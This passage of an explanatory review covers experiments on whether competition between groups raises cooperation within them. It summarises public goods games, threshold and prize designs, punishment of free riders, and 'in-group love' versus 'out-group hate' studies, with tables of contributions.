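The same reasoning works for groups of n players, a pool multiplied by a, and a contest that transfers b times the difference in earnings. A contributed unit then changes the giver's payoff by

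−1 + a/n + b(a − 1)/n.

Contributing increases a player's own earnings when b is greater than (n − a)/(a − 1). With four players and a doubled pool, this threshold is 2, the strength Puurtinen and Mappes chose. With eight players it would be 6, because each member gets a smaller share of both the pool and the winnings. With four players and a tripled pool, it would be 0.5.

The students played ten rounds of each version, in new groups every round, and half of them started with the competitive version. They earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with competition and 251 without. Payments between groups cancel out, so average earnings per round equal 20 plus the average contribution. This implies that contributions averaged about 13 units with competition and 5 without. Contributions fell from round to round in the basic game but stayed nearly constant in the competitive one.

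These earnings included no outside prize, so the whole gain came from higher contributions. Competition doesn't always raise earnings, though, because in contests like the one in *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (2010), groups lose whatever they spend trying to win.

The result is weaker evidence of team spirit than it may seem, because contributing in the competitive game cost the giver nothing and made the eight players richer as a whole. Anyone who cared even slightly about everyone's earnings should have given all 20 units. The students may have given less because each unit they contributed still put them one unit behind their group mates, as in the basic game.

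Competition also made students see their group mates more as collaborators and less as competitors. Their reported anger at people who contributed less than they did was 14 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their guilt about earning more than the others was 5 points higher. Nobody could punish or make amends, so Puurtinen and Mappes suggest that people have emotional mechanisms that promote cooperation when groups are in conflict.

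A simpler explanation is that free riding was more harmful and harder to excuse in the competitive game. When a player keeps a unit in that game, he gains nothing and each of his group mates loses a full unit, compared with half a unit in the basic game. The students also rated both games after playing both, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast.

### Prizes, rankings and elimination

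When a winning group receives a prize, its members' incentives depend on how they share it. *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems* (Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport, 2001) tested two sharing rules with 48 students at the University of Arizona. The students played 80 rounds in groups of four whose members changed every round. Each student had 50 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned half a token to every member of the group. In two of the three versions, pairs of groups competed for a prize of 208 tokens, and a group's chance of winning equaled its share of the two groups' total contributions.

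| | Selfish prediction (tokens) | Average contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 0 | 13.6 |
| Winners share the prize equally | 6.5 | 24.5 |
| Winners share the prize in proportion to their contributions | 45.5 | 39.3 |

With equal sharing, each winner receives 52 tokens. If all eight players contribute 6.5 tokens, one more token from a player raises her group's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth about half a token to her, which just covers her loss from contributing it.

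With proportional sharing, a player's expected winnings are her group's chance of winning multiplied by her share of the prize:

(group total / total of both groups) × (own contribution / group total) × 208.

Because the group total cancels out, a player's expected share of the prize is her own contribution divided by the contributions of all eight players. She therefore competes with her group mates for the prize as much as with her rivals. The high contributions under this rule show that people respond to personal rewards, not that rivalry between groups makes them more cooperative.

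The equal split is a better test. In the first round, students competing for an equally shared prize gave 26.6 tokens, hardly more than the 25.6 given without competition. In the last ten rounds, they averaged 21.1 tokens with competition and 8.7 without. Competition seems to have slowed the usual decline in giving rather than made people more generous at the start. But as Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport acknowledge, the 16 students in each version all played with one another, so there was effectively only one independent observation per version.

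In *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, Cárdenas and Mantilla (2015) ranked groups instead of offering a single prize. Their 144 participants in Bogotá stayed in the same groups of three, four or five for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens per round. After each round, they learned how their own earnings and their group's earnings ranked in the session. The rankings did not affect payoffs in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, the experimenters multiplied each player's earnings by a number from 0 for the lowest-ranked group to 2 for the highest.

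This gives players a strong incentive to contribute more. Suppose everyone in six groups of four contributes 5 tokens, so the groups tie and each player earns 12.5. If one player contributes 6, her earnings before the multiplier fall to about 11.9, but her group moves into first place and she ends with almost 24. Average contributions rose from 3.4 tokens in the first ten rounds to 7.3 in the last ten.

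Everyone played the rounds without multipliers first, so a restart effect like the one Andreoni found may explain part of the jump from 2.4 tokens in round 10 to 6.1 in round 11. It can't easily explain why contributions then kept rising, to 7.7 in the last round, because they normally fall again after a restart.

With or without money at stake, people contributed more after their group had ranked low but less after they themselves had ranked low. The drop after a low personal rank may be because people who earn little have often contributed more than their group mates and may feel exploited. However, random variation could produce the same pattern, because someone whose contributions vary at random will tend to give less after an unusually generous round, and such a round tends to lower her personal rank.

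*Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of making losers sit out. In fixed groups of four, 168 students in Valencia played ten rounds. Each student received 50 units per round, and contributions to the group's pool were doubled. In one version, the third of the groups with the lowest earnings then had to sit out the next ten rounds, receiving only their 50 units per round. In another, groups learned whether they had ranked in the bottom third, but everyone kept playing. In a third version, the lowest-earning individuals had to sit out, whatever group they were in.

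| | Contributions in rounds 1–10 | Contributions in rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking or elimination | 35% | 25% |
| Groups ranked | 42% | 35% |
| Lowest-earning individuals eliminated | 36% | 23% |
| Lowest-earning groups eliminated | 92% | 62% |

The threat to the group had a very large effect, but it didn't last. In the surviving groups, contributions fell from 85% to 28% over the last ten rounds, and by the final round they did not differ significantly from those in the other versions. The threat to individuals had no effect, which is unsurprising because a player could improve her own chance of surviving by keeping her money.

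In theory, selfish players would not contribute even to save their group, because they would expect everyone to keep their money after the elimination, and survivors would then earn no more than eliminated players. In practice, survivors contributed 62% and earned about 31 units more per round, or 310 over ten rounds. Contributing everything instead of nothing in the first ten rounds cost a player 250 units, so it paid only if it raised her group's chance of survival by at least about 80 percentage points. One player could have an effect that large, because when most groups contribute over 90%, a single free rider can easily put her group last.

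In the experiment by Eckel and colleagues, the ranking alone raised contributions from 35% to 42%, which was not a significant difference. *The Inter-Group Comparison* (Böhm and Rockenbach, 2013) found that merely comparing a group with another did raise cooperation. The timing of feedback may matter, since Eckel and colleagues revealed the rankings only after the tenth round.

### Does competition work when contributing stays just as expensive?

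If a contest also makes contributing cheaper, any rise in contributions may come from the lower cost rather than from the competition itself. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, kept the cost constant by adapting a game that Bornstein and Ben-Yossef had used in 1994. Each of six group members receives €2 and either keeps or contributes it. A contribution pays €0.60 to every member, including the contributor, who therefore loses €1.40. In the competitive version, a contribution also takes €0.60 from each of six rivals, but the contributor still loses €1.40.

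In a pilot experiment with 87 Dutch students, 70% contributed when groups competed, compared with 38% and 36% in two versions without competition. The researchers varied how much players could earn between those two versions to check that the money at stake did not explain the result.

General kindness can't explain the increase either. A contribution makes the six players €1.60 richer in total when there is no competition, but makes the twelve players €2 poorer when groups compete. People who cared equally about everyone should have contributed less under competition, but far more of the players contributed.

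Older experiments had similar results. Bornstein and Erev (1994) review three of them in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*. One found that competition raised cooperation in one-round laboratory games. Another, a 1993 field experiment by Erev, Bornstein and Galili, found the same effect among people in unequal positions who interacted over time and could contribute as much or as little as they liked. The last found that at least part of the increase came from stronger motivation rather than from the structure of the payoffs.

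### What happens after a group wins or loses?

Real rivals often meet more than once, and a defeat might discourage a group or make it try harder. In *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation*, Belinchón, Polo and colleagues (2024) examined this with 246 young men in Chile. The men played two rounds in groups of six, and each man had 5,000 pesos per round. If a group contributed at least 18,000 pesos in total, every member received a bonus of 11,000. Some groups believed they were racing a group of men from another university to this target and that only the faster group would receive the bonus. The rivals did not exist, and the researchers decided at random which groups to tell that they had succeeded in the first round.

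| | Average contribution in round 1 (pesos) | Average contribution in round 2 (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival group, told they had lost | 3,515 | 3,760 |
| Rival group, told they had won | 3,761 | 3,898 |
| No rival, told they had missed the target | 3,185 | 3,719 |
| No rival, told they had reached the target | 3,440 | 3,403 |

In the first round, before anyone had received false feedback, men with a rival gave about 340 pesos more than men without one. Among men with a rival, contributions then rose for winners and losers combined. Belinchón and colleagues conclude that both groups increased their contributions, but the winners' increase of 137 pesos was small enough to be due to chance.

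The largest increase came from men who had no rival and believed they had just missed the target. Missing a target can therefore raise contributions without competition. Jordan, Jordan and Rand argue in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* (2017) that such thresholds explain why contests raise contributions.

### How consistent is the effect?

Cárdenas and Mantilla review seven earlier public goods experiments. Contributions rose with competition in all of them, although the rules varied widely. In a 2010 experiment by Burton-Chellew and others, every group received a prize, ranging from 10% of the endowment for the worst group to 80% for the best. In one by Tan and Bolle, the group that contributed more earned a higher return on its pool. Reuben and Tyran let any number of groups tie for first place and reduced the payoffs of groups that ranked lower.

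The review does not combine these results into a single effect size, and an average would depend heavily on the size of the prizes and penalties the experimenters chose. The table shows contributions in the experiments above as percentages of the most that players could have contributed. For Rebers and Koopmans, whose participants gave all or nothing, it shows the percentage who contributed.

| Experiment | Without competition | With competition | Does contributing pay for a selfish player in the contest? |
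|---|---|---|---|
| Puurtinen and Mappes | 25% | 67% | It makes no difference |
| Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport, equal sharing | 27% | 49% | Only up to 13% of the endowment |
| Cárdenas and Mantilla | 34% | 73% | Yes, when the groups are tied |
| Eckel and colleagues, groups eliminated | 35% | 92% | Not if everyone is selfish |
| Rebers and Koopmans, pilot | 37% | 70% | No |
| Rebers and Koopmans, main experiment | 41% | 53% | No |
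| Belinchón and colleagues, first round | 66% | 73% | Only if it decides who gets the bonus |

Competition between groups raised cooperation within them in all of these experiments, by 7 to 57 percentage points. Selfish incentives don't predict the size of the increase well. Contributions rose by 33 points in the pilot by Rebers and Koopmans, where contributing was never profitable, but by only 22 points in Arizona, where the equally shared prize made small contributions profitable.

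The 12-point increase in Rebers and Koopmans' main experiment was not statistically significant. The game was the same as in the pilot, except that participants could punish one another afterward. The option to punish might have weakened the effect of competition, but with samples this small, the difference between the two experiments could also be due to chance.

### Do people punish free riders more when groups compete?

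Punishing a free rider is itself a social dilemma. The punisher bears the cost, but the whole group benefits if the free rider starts contributing, so each member would rather someone else did the punishing. Competition between groups could make members more willing to punish free riders themselves, because a free rider now helps the other group win.

Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen studied the effect of competition between groups in an experiment that the Max Planck Society describes in *Selfless behaviour brings success for all* (2011). Participants played 30 rounds of a game in which money put into a shared pool was doubled. In some groups, members could deduct points from selfish members but lost points themselves for doing so. Some groups also competed to have the most money in their joint account at the end. Members of competing groups punished free riders quickly and at their own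 expense instead of waiting for others to do it.

In a 30-round game, participants can punish free riders to help their group win, since a free rider who reforms early can contribute for many more rounds. Rebers and Koopmans removed this motive by having their 122 participants contribute only once and then punish only once, when punishment could no longer affect who won. Every €0.10 a participant spent on punishment took €0.30 from a group mate.

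Participants spent an average of €0.39 on punishing free riders when groups competed and €0.17 when they did not, even though slightly more people free rode without competition. They did not punish contributors more, spending €0.07 on this with competition and €0.04 and €0.07 in the two versions without it. A free rider cost each group mate €0.60 whether or not groups were competing, so a greater personal loss can't explain the extra punishment, though it might explain the extra anger among the Finnish students. But in the contest, free riding also left each rival €0.60 better off.

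The statistical evidence is borderline. The difference was significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.041) but fell short of the usual standard in one that allowed for similarities between members of the same group (p = 0.074). Rebers and Koopmans accept the second result because they had predicted its direction.

Participants' punishment depended far more on how much they expected others to punish, and this link was stronger when groups competed. The researchers asked about these expectations only after the punishment stage, so some participants may have assumed that others had behaved as they had. If expectations do affect punishment, people punish free riders more when they expect others to do so, much as conditional cooperators contribute more when they expect others to contribute. Competition between groups will then increase punishment mainly in groups whose members already expect it from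 one another.

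## Is it the rivalry or the prize that raises contributions?

Most contests between groups offer a prize to the group that contributes more. This gives members both a rival to beat and a total to pass, which economists call a threshold. A threshold can exist without a rival. For example, a foundation might promise a charity an extra grant if its volunteers raise a certain sum, and no other charity would lose as a result. If thresholds alone make people contribute more, contests may raise contributions for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

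Jordan, Jordan and Rand found in the four studies of *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* that rivalry added nothing to the effect of a threshold. But other researchers have raised contributions just by letting groups compare themselves with one another, with no prize.

### Why a threshold can make contributing pay

In the game where four players have 20 units each and the experimenter doubles the pool, contributing a unit costs the giver half a unit. A bonus of 15 units for every member if the group contributes at least 40 can change a player's best choice. If the other three give 30 in total, the fourth can secure the bonus by giving 10, which costs her 5 units and earns her 15. She does best to keep her money if the others give only 10, because the group can't reach 40 even if she gives everything, or if they reach 40 without her.

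A player therefore gains from contributing only if the contribution can decide whether the group reaches the threshold. According to Belinchón and colleagues, theory predicts that groups playing such a game repeatedly will move toward either nobody giving anything or everybody giving just enough to reach the threshold (10 units each in the example). In a contest, the threshold is the rival group's total, which nobody knows in advance, so a contribution improves the group's chance of winning rather than guaranteeing a bonus.

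Some contests have no threshold. In Puurtinen and Mappes's game, for example, a contributed unit was worth the same to a group whether the group was ahead or behind.

### Four studies with and without a rival

Jordan and colleagues recruited 2,828 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant was in a group of ten and decided once how many of 30 units, worth a cent each, to put into a pool that the researchers doubled and shared equally among the group. Each unit contributed returned 0.2 units to the giver.

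In the control version, participants could not win a prize. In the competition version, two groups competed, and each member of the group that contributed more won 10 extra units. In the social threshold version, members won the same prize if their group beat the total that another group had contributed earlier, but the result did not affect the other group's earnings. In the non-social threshold version, added in Study 2, the group had to beat a randomly chosen number. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

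| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52% | 54% | 59% | 58% |
| Competition | 65% | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| Social threshold | 70% | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| Non-social threshold | – | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Each study after the first dealt with an objection to the one before. In Study 1, mentioning another group might have made people feel they were competing when they weren't, so Study 2 included a threshold with no other group. The researchers also told everyone who faced a threshold in Study 2 to expect it to be around 200 of a possible 300 units. That number might have encouraged people to give more, so in Study 3 the researchers told control participants that groups typically contributed 200 units. Contributions in the control version were still well below those in the other versions. In Study 4, the only prize for a successful group was that its members were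 called "gold-star contributors."

When the researchers pooled all four studies, the three kinds of threshold had nearly identical effects. The pooled data gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.8 percentage points between the competition and the other two thresholds combined, and they found none. A difference of a few points could still exist, but it would be small compared with the 10 to 20 points by which the thresholds raised contributions.

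Participants noticed the rivalry, but it did not make them more generous to their own group. After contributing, they said how happy they would be if a member of their own group, or of another group, won or lost money in a future study. Those in the competition version cared less about outgroup members than participants in any other version, although on average they still preferred them to win. All three thresholds made people care slightly more about their own group, and competition had no larger an effect than the other two.

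An earlier experiment also raised contributions without requiring any group to lose. Reuben and Tyran (2008), in *Everyone is a Winner*, had students play ten ordinary rounds and then ten in which five groups competed but any number could tie for first place. Groups that fell behind lost part of their earnings. When the last-place group lost 80%, average contributions rose from 6.3 to 18.4 of 20 units. When it lost only 20%, they rose from 10.0 to 13.7. The size of the penalty seems to matter a great deal, though the two versions also differed in group size and took place in different countries. The test is less clean than those by Jordan and colleagues because a group that contributed more could still push others down the ranking.

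### Was it the money?

The prize in Jordan and colleagues' game was too small to explain much of what people gave. They attribute the effect of thresholds partly to self-interest, since a contribution may win the contributor a prize. But contributing all 30 units cost a player 24, and the prize was worth only 10 to her, so she lost money by giving everything even if her contribution was certain to decide the contest. The smallest possible contribution, 5 units, cost her 4. She could expect to gain from it only if it raised her group's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points, and a single small gift will rarely matter that much in a group of ten. Participants in the competition gave about 21 units on average.

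Some may have given for the sake of the group, whose ten members together stood to win 100 units. Others may have been conditional cooperators, who gave more because they expected the threshold to make their group mates give more. People also seem to like reaching a goal, since the gold star in Study 4 worked about as well as the money. The results are therefore better evidence that people don't need a rival to give more than that they respond to financial incentives.

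### What happens when there is nothing to win?

If rivalry matters in itself, groups should contribute more when they can compare their results, even when winning earns them nothing. Tan and Bolle (2007), in *Team competition and the public goods game*, tested competition between two groups with and without prize money for the winner. In one-round games, competition raised cooperation with or without the prize. In repeated games, cooperation lasted when there was prize money. Players gave less after a win and more after a loss, so comparing results can also make the leading group relax.

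Burton-Chellew and West (2012) compared two kinds of feedback in a public goods game. According to Cárdenas and Mantilla, some participants learned how their group had done compared with other groups, while the control participants learned how members had done within their own group. Participants who saw the comparison between groups contributed more. But the control participants could see that people who gave less had earned more, which may have discouraged them from giving. The comparison between groups may therefore have caused only part of the difference.

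Böhm and Rockenbach avoided this problem by telling all participants their own group's average contribution after each round. Some participants also learned the average of one other group, whose choices had no effect on their earnings. The 216 students in Erfurt played 20 rounds in fixed groups, with 12 tokens per round. Each contributed token returned 0.7 to every member in groups of three and 0.4 in groups of four.

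| Average contribution (tokens) | First round | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, own group only | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Groups of three, both groups | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Groups of four, own group only | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Groups of four, both groups | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Overall, students contributed about 40% more when they could see another group. The first-round difference could have been due to chance, but the gap grew as contributions fell in groups without a comparison. Contributions didn't fall at all in groups of three that could see another group.

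Böhm and Rockenbach also estimated that a student who had given 2 tokens more than her group mates would cut her contribution by about 1.3 tokens in the next round. If her group was also 2 tokens behind the other group, she would cut it by only about 0.8. Contributions decline in ordinary public goods games because people who give more than their group mates cut back to match them, and comparison with the other group weakened this tendency.

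The researchers take this as a sign that people want their group to be ahead. But students also reduced their contributions when their group was ahead, by about half as much as they raised them when it was behind. People who simply copy others would also move toward the other group's average from both directions, and they would raise overall contributions if those who were behind moved further than those who were ahead.

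Sausgruber (2005), in *Testing for Team Spirit*, favors an explanation of this kind. He had 212 students in Innsbruck play 20 rounds in teams of four, with 20 points per round. Teams that could see each other's results contributed an average of 12.9 points, compared with 10.9 in teams that saw only their own. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.06, one-sided test), but by the last round the teams that could see each other's results were giving almost twice as much, 8.6 points against 4.4. Seeing other teams' results mainly affected the lowest contributions and had no effect on the highest.

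He also set up some pairs in which only one team could see the other. Teams that could see another team without being seen gave 10.4 points, and teams that knew they were being watched gave 9.6. Neither figure differed clearly from the 10.9 points that isolated teams gave. If people just wanted to beat a group they could see, the teams that could see another should have given more than the isolated teams. However, only eight teams played in each role, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

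The two kinds of information may also work best together. In *Using Public Goods Game Experiments to Design Cooperative Environments*, Merrett (2012) found the highest cooperation when players could compare themselves both with their own group and with other groups. Comparison with a group that gave more had a greater effect than comparison with one that gave less, as in Erfurt.

Comparing groups doesn't reliably stop contributions from declining, though. When Cárdenas and Mantilla ranked groups in Bogotá without paying them for their rank, average contributions fell from 4.5 tokens to 2.4 over the ten rounds.

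### Is coming out ahead a prize in itself?

Jordan and colleagues ran Study 4 because of findings like these. If people will contribute more to become gold-star contributors, they may also contribute more to call themselves winners, since winning usually brings status and a good reputation outside the laboratory. A comparison between groups could then work as a threshold with a symbolic prize, even if the experimenter never mentions a prize.

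This is plausible, but it makes the threshold explanation very broad. If the satisfaction of beating another group counts as a prize, hardly any result could show that rivalry matters, because any effect of rivalry would also be an effect of that prize. Study 4 shows only that a symbolic prize works equally well when a group just has to beat a number. It can't show that the students in Erfurt, who had no label and no target, were responding to the same thing.

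In a 2018 commentary on *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, Majolo and Romero argue that competition always involves a threshold, because an animal or a group has to outperform its opponent to win. A stag, for example, needs larger antlers than his rival. They conclude that separating competition from thresholds in a laboratory reveals little about how cooperation evolved. But they accept that thresholds also exist without competition, as when an animal must sleep high enough in a tree to be safe from predators. Their argument therefore doesn't support the claim that rivalry has an effect of its own on contributions.

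A greater weakness of the four studies is that they gave rivalry little chance to affect contributions. Participants were strangers online who made a single decision. They could earn at most 30 cents plus their share of the pool and a prize of 10 cents. They never saw the rival group, and the researchers matched people into groups only after collecting all the decisions. Members of a sports club or a neighborhood might care much more about beating a rival they know. The experiments in Erfurt and Innsbruck also suggest that comparison between groups mainly slows the decline in contributions over many rounds, which a one-round game can't show.

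Contributions also had limited room to rise. They averaged around 70% with any threshold, but varied so widely that most participants must have given nearly everything or nearly nothing. Those already giving everything could not give more when they had a rival.

### How to separate the two

A complete test needs four versions of the game.

| | No group loses | A rival group loses |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Ordinary public goods game | Each contribution costs the rivals money, whoever is ahead |
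| Threshold | Prize for passing a fixed total | Prize for the group that gives more |

Jordan and colleagues tested every combination except a rival without a threshold. They acknowledge that rivalry might raise contributions only when there is no threshold, but consider this unlikely. Rebers and Koopmans used the missing combination, in which each contribution cost the rivals money and no total triggered a prize. A threshold therefore can't explain the large increase in contributions in their pilot, but their main experiment did not clearly confirm that increase.

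A better-controlled experiment could adapt the contest in Finland. In one condition, the losing group would pay the winners twice the difference in earnings, as before. In the other, the experimenter would pay or collect the same amount, based on what another group had earned earlier. A contribution would have the same effect on the giver and her group mates in both conditions, but it would hurt rivals only in the contest. If people still gave more in the contest, neither a threshold nor a lower cost could be the reason. Running several rounds with visible results, and using groups that already mean something to their members, would make any effect of rivalry easier to detect.

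Changing only the wording of the instructions also holds the payoffs constant. In an experiment with 120 people in Canada, groups of three faced a risk of losing all their earnings in each round, which they could reduce by contributing. People contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money when the instructions described this risk as losing out to rival firms than when they described it as going bankrupt in an uncertain economy. The gap seemed to narrow when the risk was high and people had a strong reason to contribute anyway, though this result was borderline (p = 0.057). A rival may therefore matter most when people have little else to motivate them, which would also explain why adding a rival to a prize did not raise contributions further.

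## Do contributors to a group conflict want to help their own side or hurt the other?

People who pay to support their group usually avoid harming a rival group if they can help their own side just as much without doing so. They show less concern for the rivals when choosing between helping them and leaving them alone. When German students faced supporters of a far-right party, about half of the students who contributed chose to harm the other group.

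Ordinary contests cannot show whether contributors want to help their own group or hurt the other. In Rebers and Koopmans' experiment, for example, each contribution both earned money for the contributor's group and took money from its rivals, so contributors could have wanted either result.

### Why a contribution doesn't reveal its motive

The intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), which Gary Bornstein described in 1992, has the same structure. In an example with two groups of three, each player has 10 tokens and earns 2 units for each token they keep. Each token they contribute gives 1 unit to every member of their own group, including themselves, and takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

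Giving a token costs the giver 1 unit, because she gets back 1 instead of 2. Her two group mates gain 1 each, so her group gains 1 overall. The three rivals lose 3 in total, so the six players together lose 2. The table shows what each member of a group earns when everyone within each group makes the same choice.

| | Rivals give everything | Rivals keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| Own group gives everything | 0 | 30 |
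| Own group keeps everything | −10 | 20 |

Each player earns more by keeping, but a group earns more when its members give, whatever the other group does. If everyone in both groups gives, each player ends with nothing, instead of the 20 they would have if everyone kept. A group that stops its members from giving therefore gains only if the other group does the same.

Suppose a player values a unit received by a group mate as much as *a* units of her own, and a unit received by a rival as much as *r* units of her own. Giving a token is worthwhile to her if 2*a* − 3*r* is greater than 1. The table shows what four such players would do. The last column shows their choices if they can also put tokens into a harmless pool, which helps their own group by the same amount but does not affect the rivals.

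| Player | *a* | *r* | Choice in the IPD | Choice with a harmless pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cares mainly about her group | 0.7 | 0.1 | Gives | Gives to the harmless pool |
| Bob wants the rivals to lose | 0 | −0.6 | Gives | Gives to the harmful pool |
| Carol cares only about herself | 0 | 0 | Keeps | Keeps |
| Dan cares about everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | Keeps | Gives to the harmless pool |

In the plain intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), someone who wants to help their own side and someone who wants to hurt the other side both contribute. A selfish person and a person who doesn't want to hurt the rivals both contribute nothing. Adding a pool that helps the contributor's side without harming the rivals lets researchers tell apart the two people in each pair.

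### What do people do when they can help without harming?

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) introduced this second pool in a paper on "in-group love" and "out-group hate" as reasons for joining a conflict between groups. They called the new game the IPD-MD. MD stands for "maximizing difference," because the harmful pool suits someone who wants the largest possible gap between the groups' total earnings. A token in that pool widens the gap by 4 units, compared with 1 unit in the harmless pool.

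The 240 men in the experiment put 47% of their tokens into the pool that only helped their own group and under 6% into the pool that also hurt the rivals. When members of a group could talk to one another before deciding, the figures were 68% and 4%. Both pools cost the giver the same and helped his group equally, so even slight ill will toward the rivals should have led anyone who gave to choose the harmful pool.

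In the plain IPD, by contrast, discussion cut efficiency from 65% to 32%. If efficiency means total earnings as a share of the most the players could earn, it equals the share of tokens kept, because each contributed token adds 3 units to one side's earnings and takes 3 from the other's. Players would then have contributed about 35% of their tokens without discussion and 68% with it.

Discussion made people give more in both games. With 10 tokens each, it would lower the average player's earnings from about 13 units to 6 in the plain IPD, but raise them from about 23 to 26 in the IPD-MD. Group members seem to have persuaded one another to support their group, which did damage only when they had no way to help it without hurting the other group.

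The low rate of giving in the plain IPD also suggests that some players keep their tokens to avoid doing harm. Chen and Li's estimated weights suggest the same. For a player who is ahead, they correspond to values of about 0.9 for *a* and 0.48 for *r*. If these values carry over from pairs to larger groups, such a player would keep her tokens in the plain IPD but give to the harmless pool when there is one.

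Players also preferred the harmless pool when the game was repeated. Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein (2012) created a history of conflict by offering groups only the harmful pool for a number of rounds, then added the harmless one. Weisel and Böhm (2015) report in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* that the results were similar to the original experiment's. Across the two studies, players put only 4–6% of their tokens into the harmful pool.

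These experiments leave out a common reason for harming an enemy, which is to make it less dangerous. In a single round of the IPD-MD, taking money from the rivals doesn't protect one's own group, because everyone chooses at the same time. The results show that few people harm a rival group for the sake of harming it, but not that people would hold back if harm were useful. In the plain IPD, many players helped their own group even though this harmed the rivals.

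### Do real rivals behave differently?

The men in the first experiment had no reason to dislike the other group, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs online. They put each fan in a group of three fans of the same club. Each fan could keep €40 or put all of it into a pool that paid €20 to each group member. They paid only six randomly chosen participants, so the stakes were mostly hypothetical.

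The opposing group supported the same club, a club with no special rivalry, or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for a Dortmund fan. Each fan played the plain IPD, the IPD-MD, or a new "positive" version that replaced the harmful pool with a shared pool that paid €20 to all six players. In the positive version, a fan who contributed could help only her own group or help both groups at the same cost.

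In both versions with two pools, the less friendly choice leaves each rival €20 worse off than the friendlier one, and the contributor's group earns the same either way. Someone who cares only about final earnings should therefore treat the two versions alike. However, the less friendly choice harms rivals in the IPD-MD, while in the positive version it withholds help from them.

In a second study, 1,550 students at three German universities played the same games as supporters of four mainstream parties. Some faced supporters of the NPD, a far-right party that supporters of all four parties saw as morally opposed to their own. The table shows the approximate share of contributors who made the less friendly choice, calculated from Weisel and Böhm's statistical estimates.

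| Opposing group | Fans who chose harm | Fans who refused help | Party supporters who chose harm | Party supporters who refused help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same club or party | 33% | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Weak rival | 22% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Strong rival | 33% | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| Far-right NPD | – | – | 49% | 85% |

Stronger rivalry made people much less willing to help the other group but had little effect on their willingness to harm it. The NPD was the exception, and even there half of the contributors chose the harmless pool. As in the earlier experiments, more people contributed when they could choose between two pools. The share rose from 58% to 83% among the fans and from 36% to 68% among the students.

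In the plain IPD, about a quarter of the students contributed against supporters of their own party and about half against supporters of the NPD. Students may have contributed less against their own party's supporters because they didn't want to hurt people like themselves. Against NPD supporters, they either cared less about the harm or partly wanted to cause it.

The football fans did far more harm than participants in the earlier experiments, but rivalry does not explain why. A third of the contributors who faced fans of their *own* club chose the harmful pool, the same share as among those who faced a bitter rival. Some may have treated the game as a match to win, and others may have misread the rules. The individual percentages are also imprecise because there were only about 44 people in each combination of game and opponent.

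### Why is refusing help easier than doing harm?

Weisel and Böhm offer several explanations for why people are more willing to refuse help to rivals than to harm them. People generally judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful failure to act, so a fan may feel worse about taking €20 from a rival than about not giving it to him. Status may also matter, since earlier work by Halevy and others found that harming an outgroup lowers a person's prestige but makes her look more dominant, whereas helping an outgroup reduces both her prestige and her apparent dominance. Someone who wants her group's respect therefore has a reason to avoid helping its rivals, even if she has nothing against them.

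Calling every refusal "outgroup hate," as the researchers do, is too simple. Dortmund fans may refuse to send money to Schalke fans because they dislike them, want their own side to come out ahead, or feel that helping a rival would be disloyal.

An experiment with 144 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested whether harming and refusing help come from similar motives. Each student played both the IPD-MD and the positive version, with 10 tokens in each, and did not learn the others' choices between games. Students who gave more to the harmful pool in the IPD-MD also tended to give more to the group-only pool in the positive version. The correlation was 0.48 when the IPD-MD came first and 0.72 when it came second.

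The same students tended to choose the less friendly option in both versions, even though it was a different pool in each. General generosity can't explain this. If some students had just given more to every pool, the amounts they gave to the two group-only pools would also have been correlated, but they were practically unrelated. This pattern is good evidence for a shared motive, although it doesn't show whether the motive is dislike or a wish to be ahead.

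Students who first had a chance to help the other group later gave very little to the harmful pool, and significantly less than students who played the IPD-MD first. An earlier chance to do harm did not make students less helpful later.

One possible reason is that helping only one's own group is the unfriendly choice in the positive version. A student who feels unfriendly can then choose the same option in the IPD-MD without harming anybody. Or the students may have noticed the difference between the two games and guessed that the researchers were interested in harm. In either case, the amount of hostility measured in the IPD-MD depends partly on what participants did just before.

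The link between commitment to the group and students' choices also depended on the order of the games. When the IPD-MD came first, students who cared more about their group gave more to both pools, including the one that hurt the other group. When the positive version came first, commitment was linked to helping the group but not to the less friendly choices. This link is only a correlation, and the students answered the commitment questions after playing, so their answers may have reflected what they had just done.

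### Do people want to help their group, or everyone?

Researchers cannot use the IPD-MD to distinguish players who care mainly about their own group from players who care about everyone. Both put their tokens into the pool that helps their own group without hurting the rivals, since players who care about everyone have no way to help the rivals. Some of the contributions that researchers count as love for the ingroup may therefore come from people who would rather help both sides.

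Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, put participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, in groups of four. Participants could keep their money, give it to their own group (parochial cooperation), or give it to a collective pool for both groups (universal cooperation). For half of the participants, parochial cooperation also took money from the other group.

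| | Own group's pool, no harm to rivals | Own group's pool, harm to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (101 people) | 3.7 of 10 units | 2.8 of 10 units |
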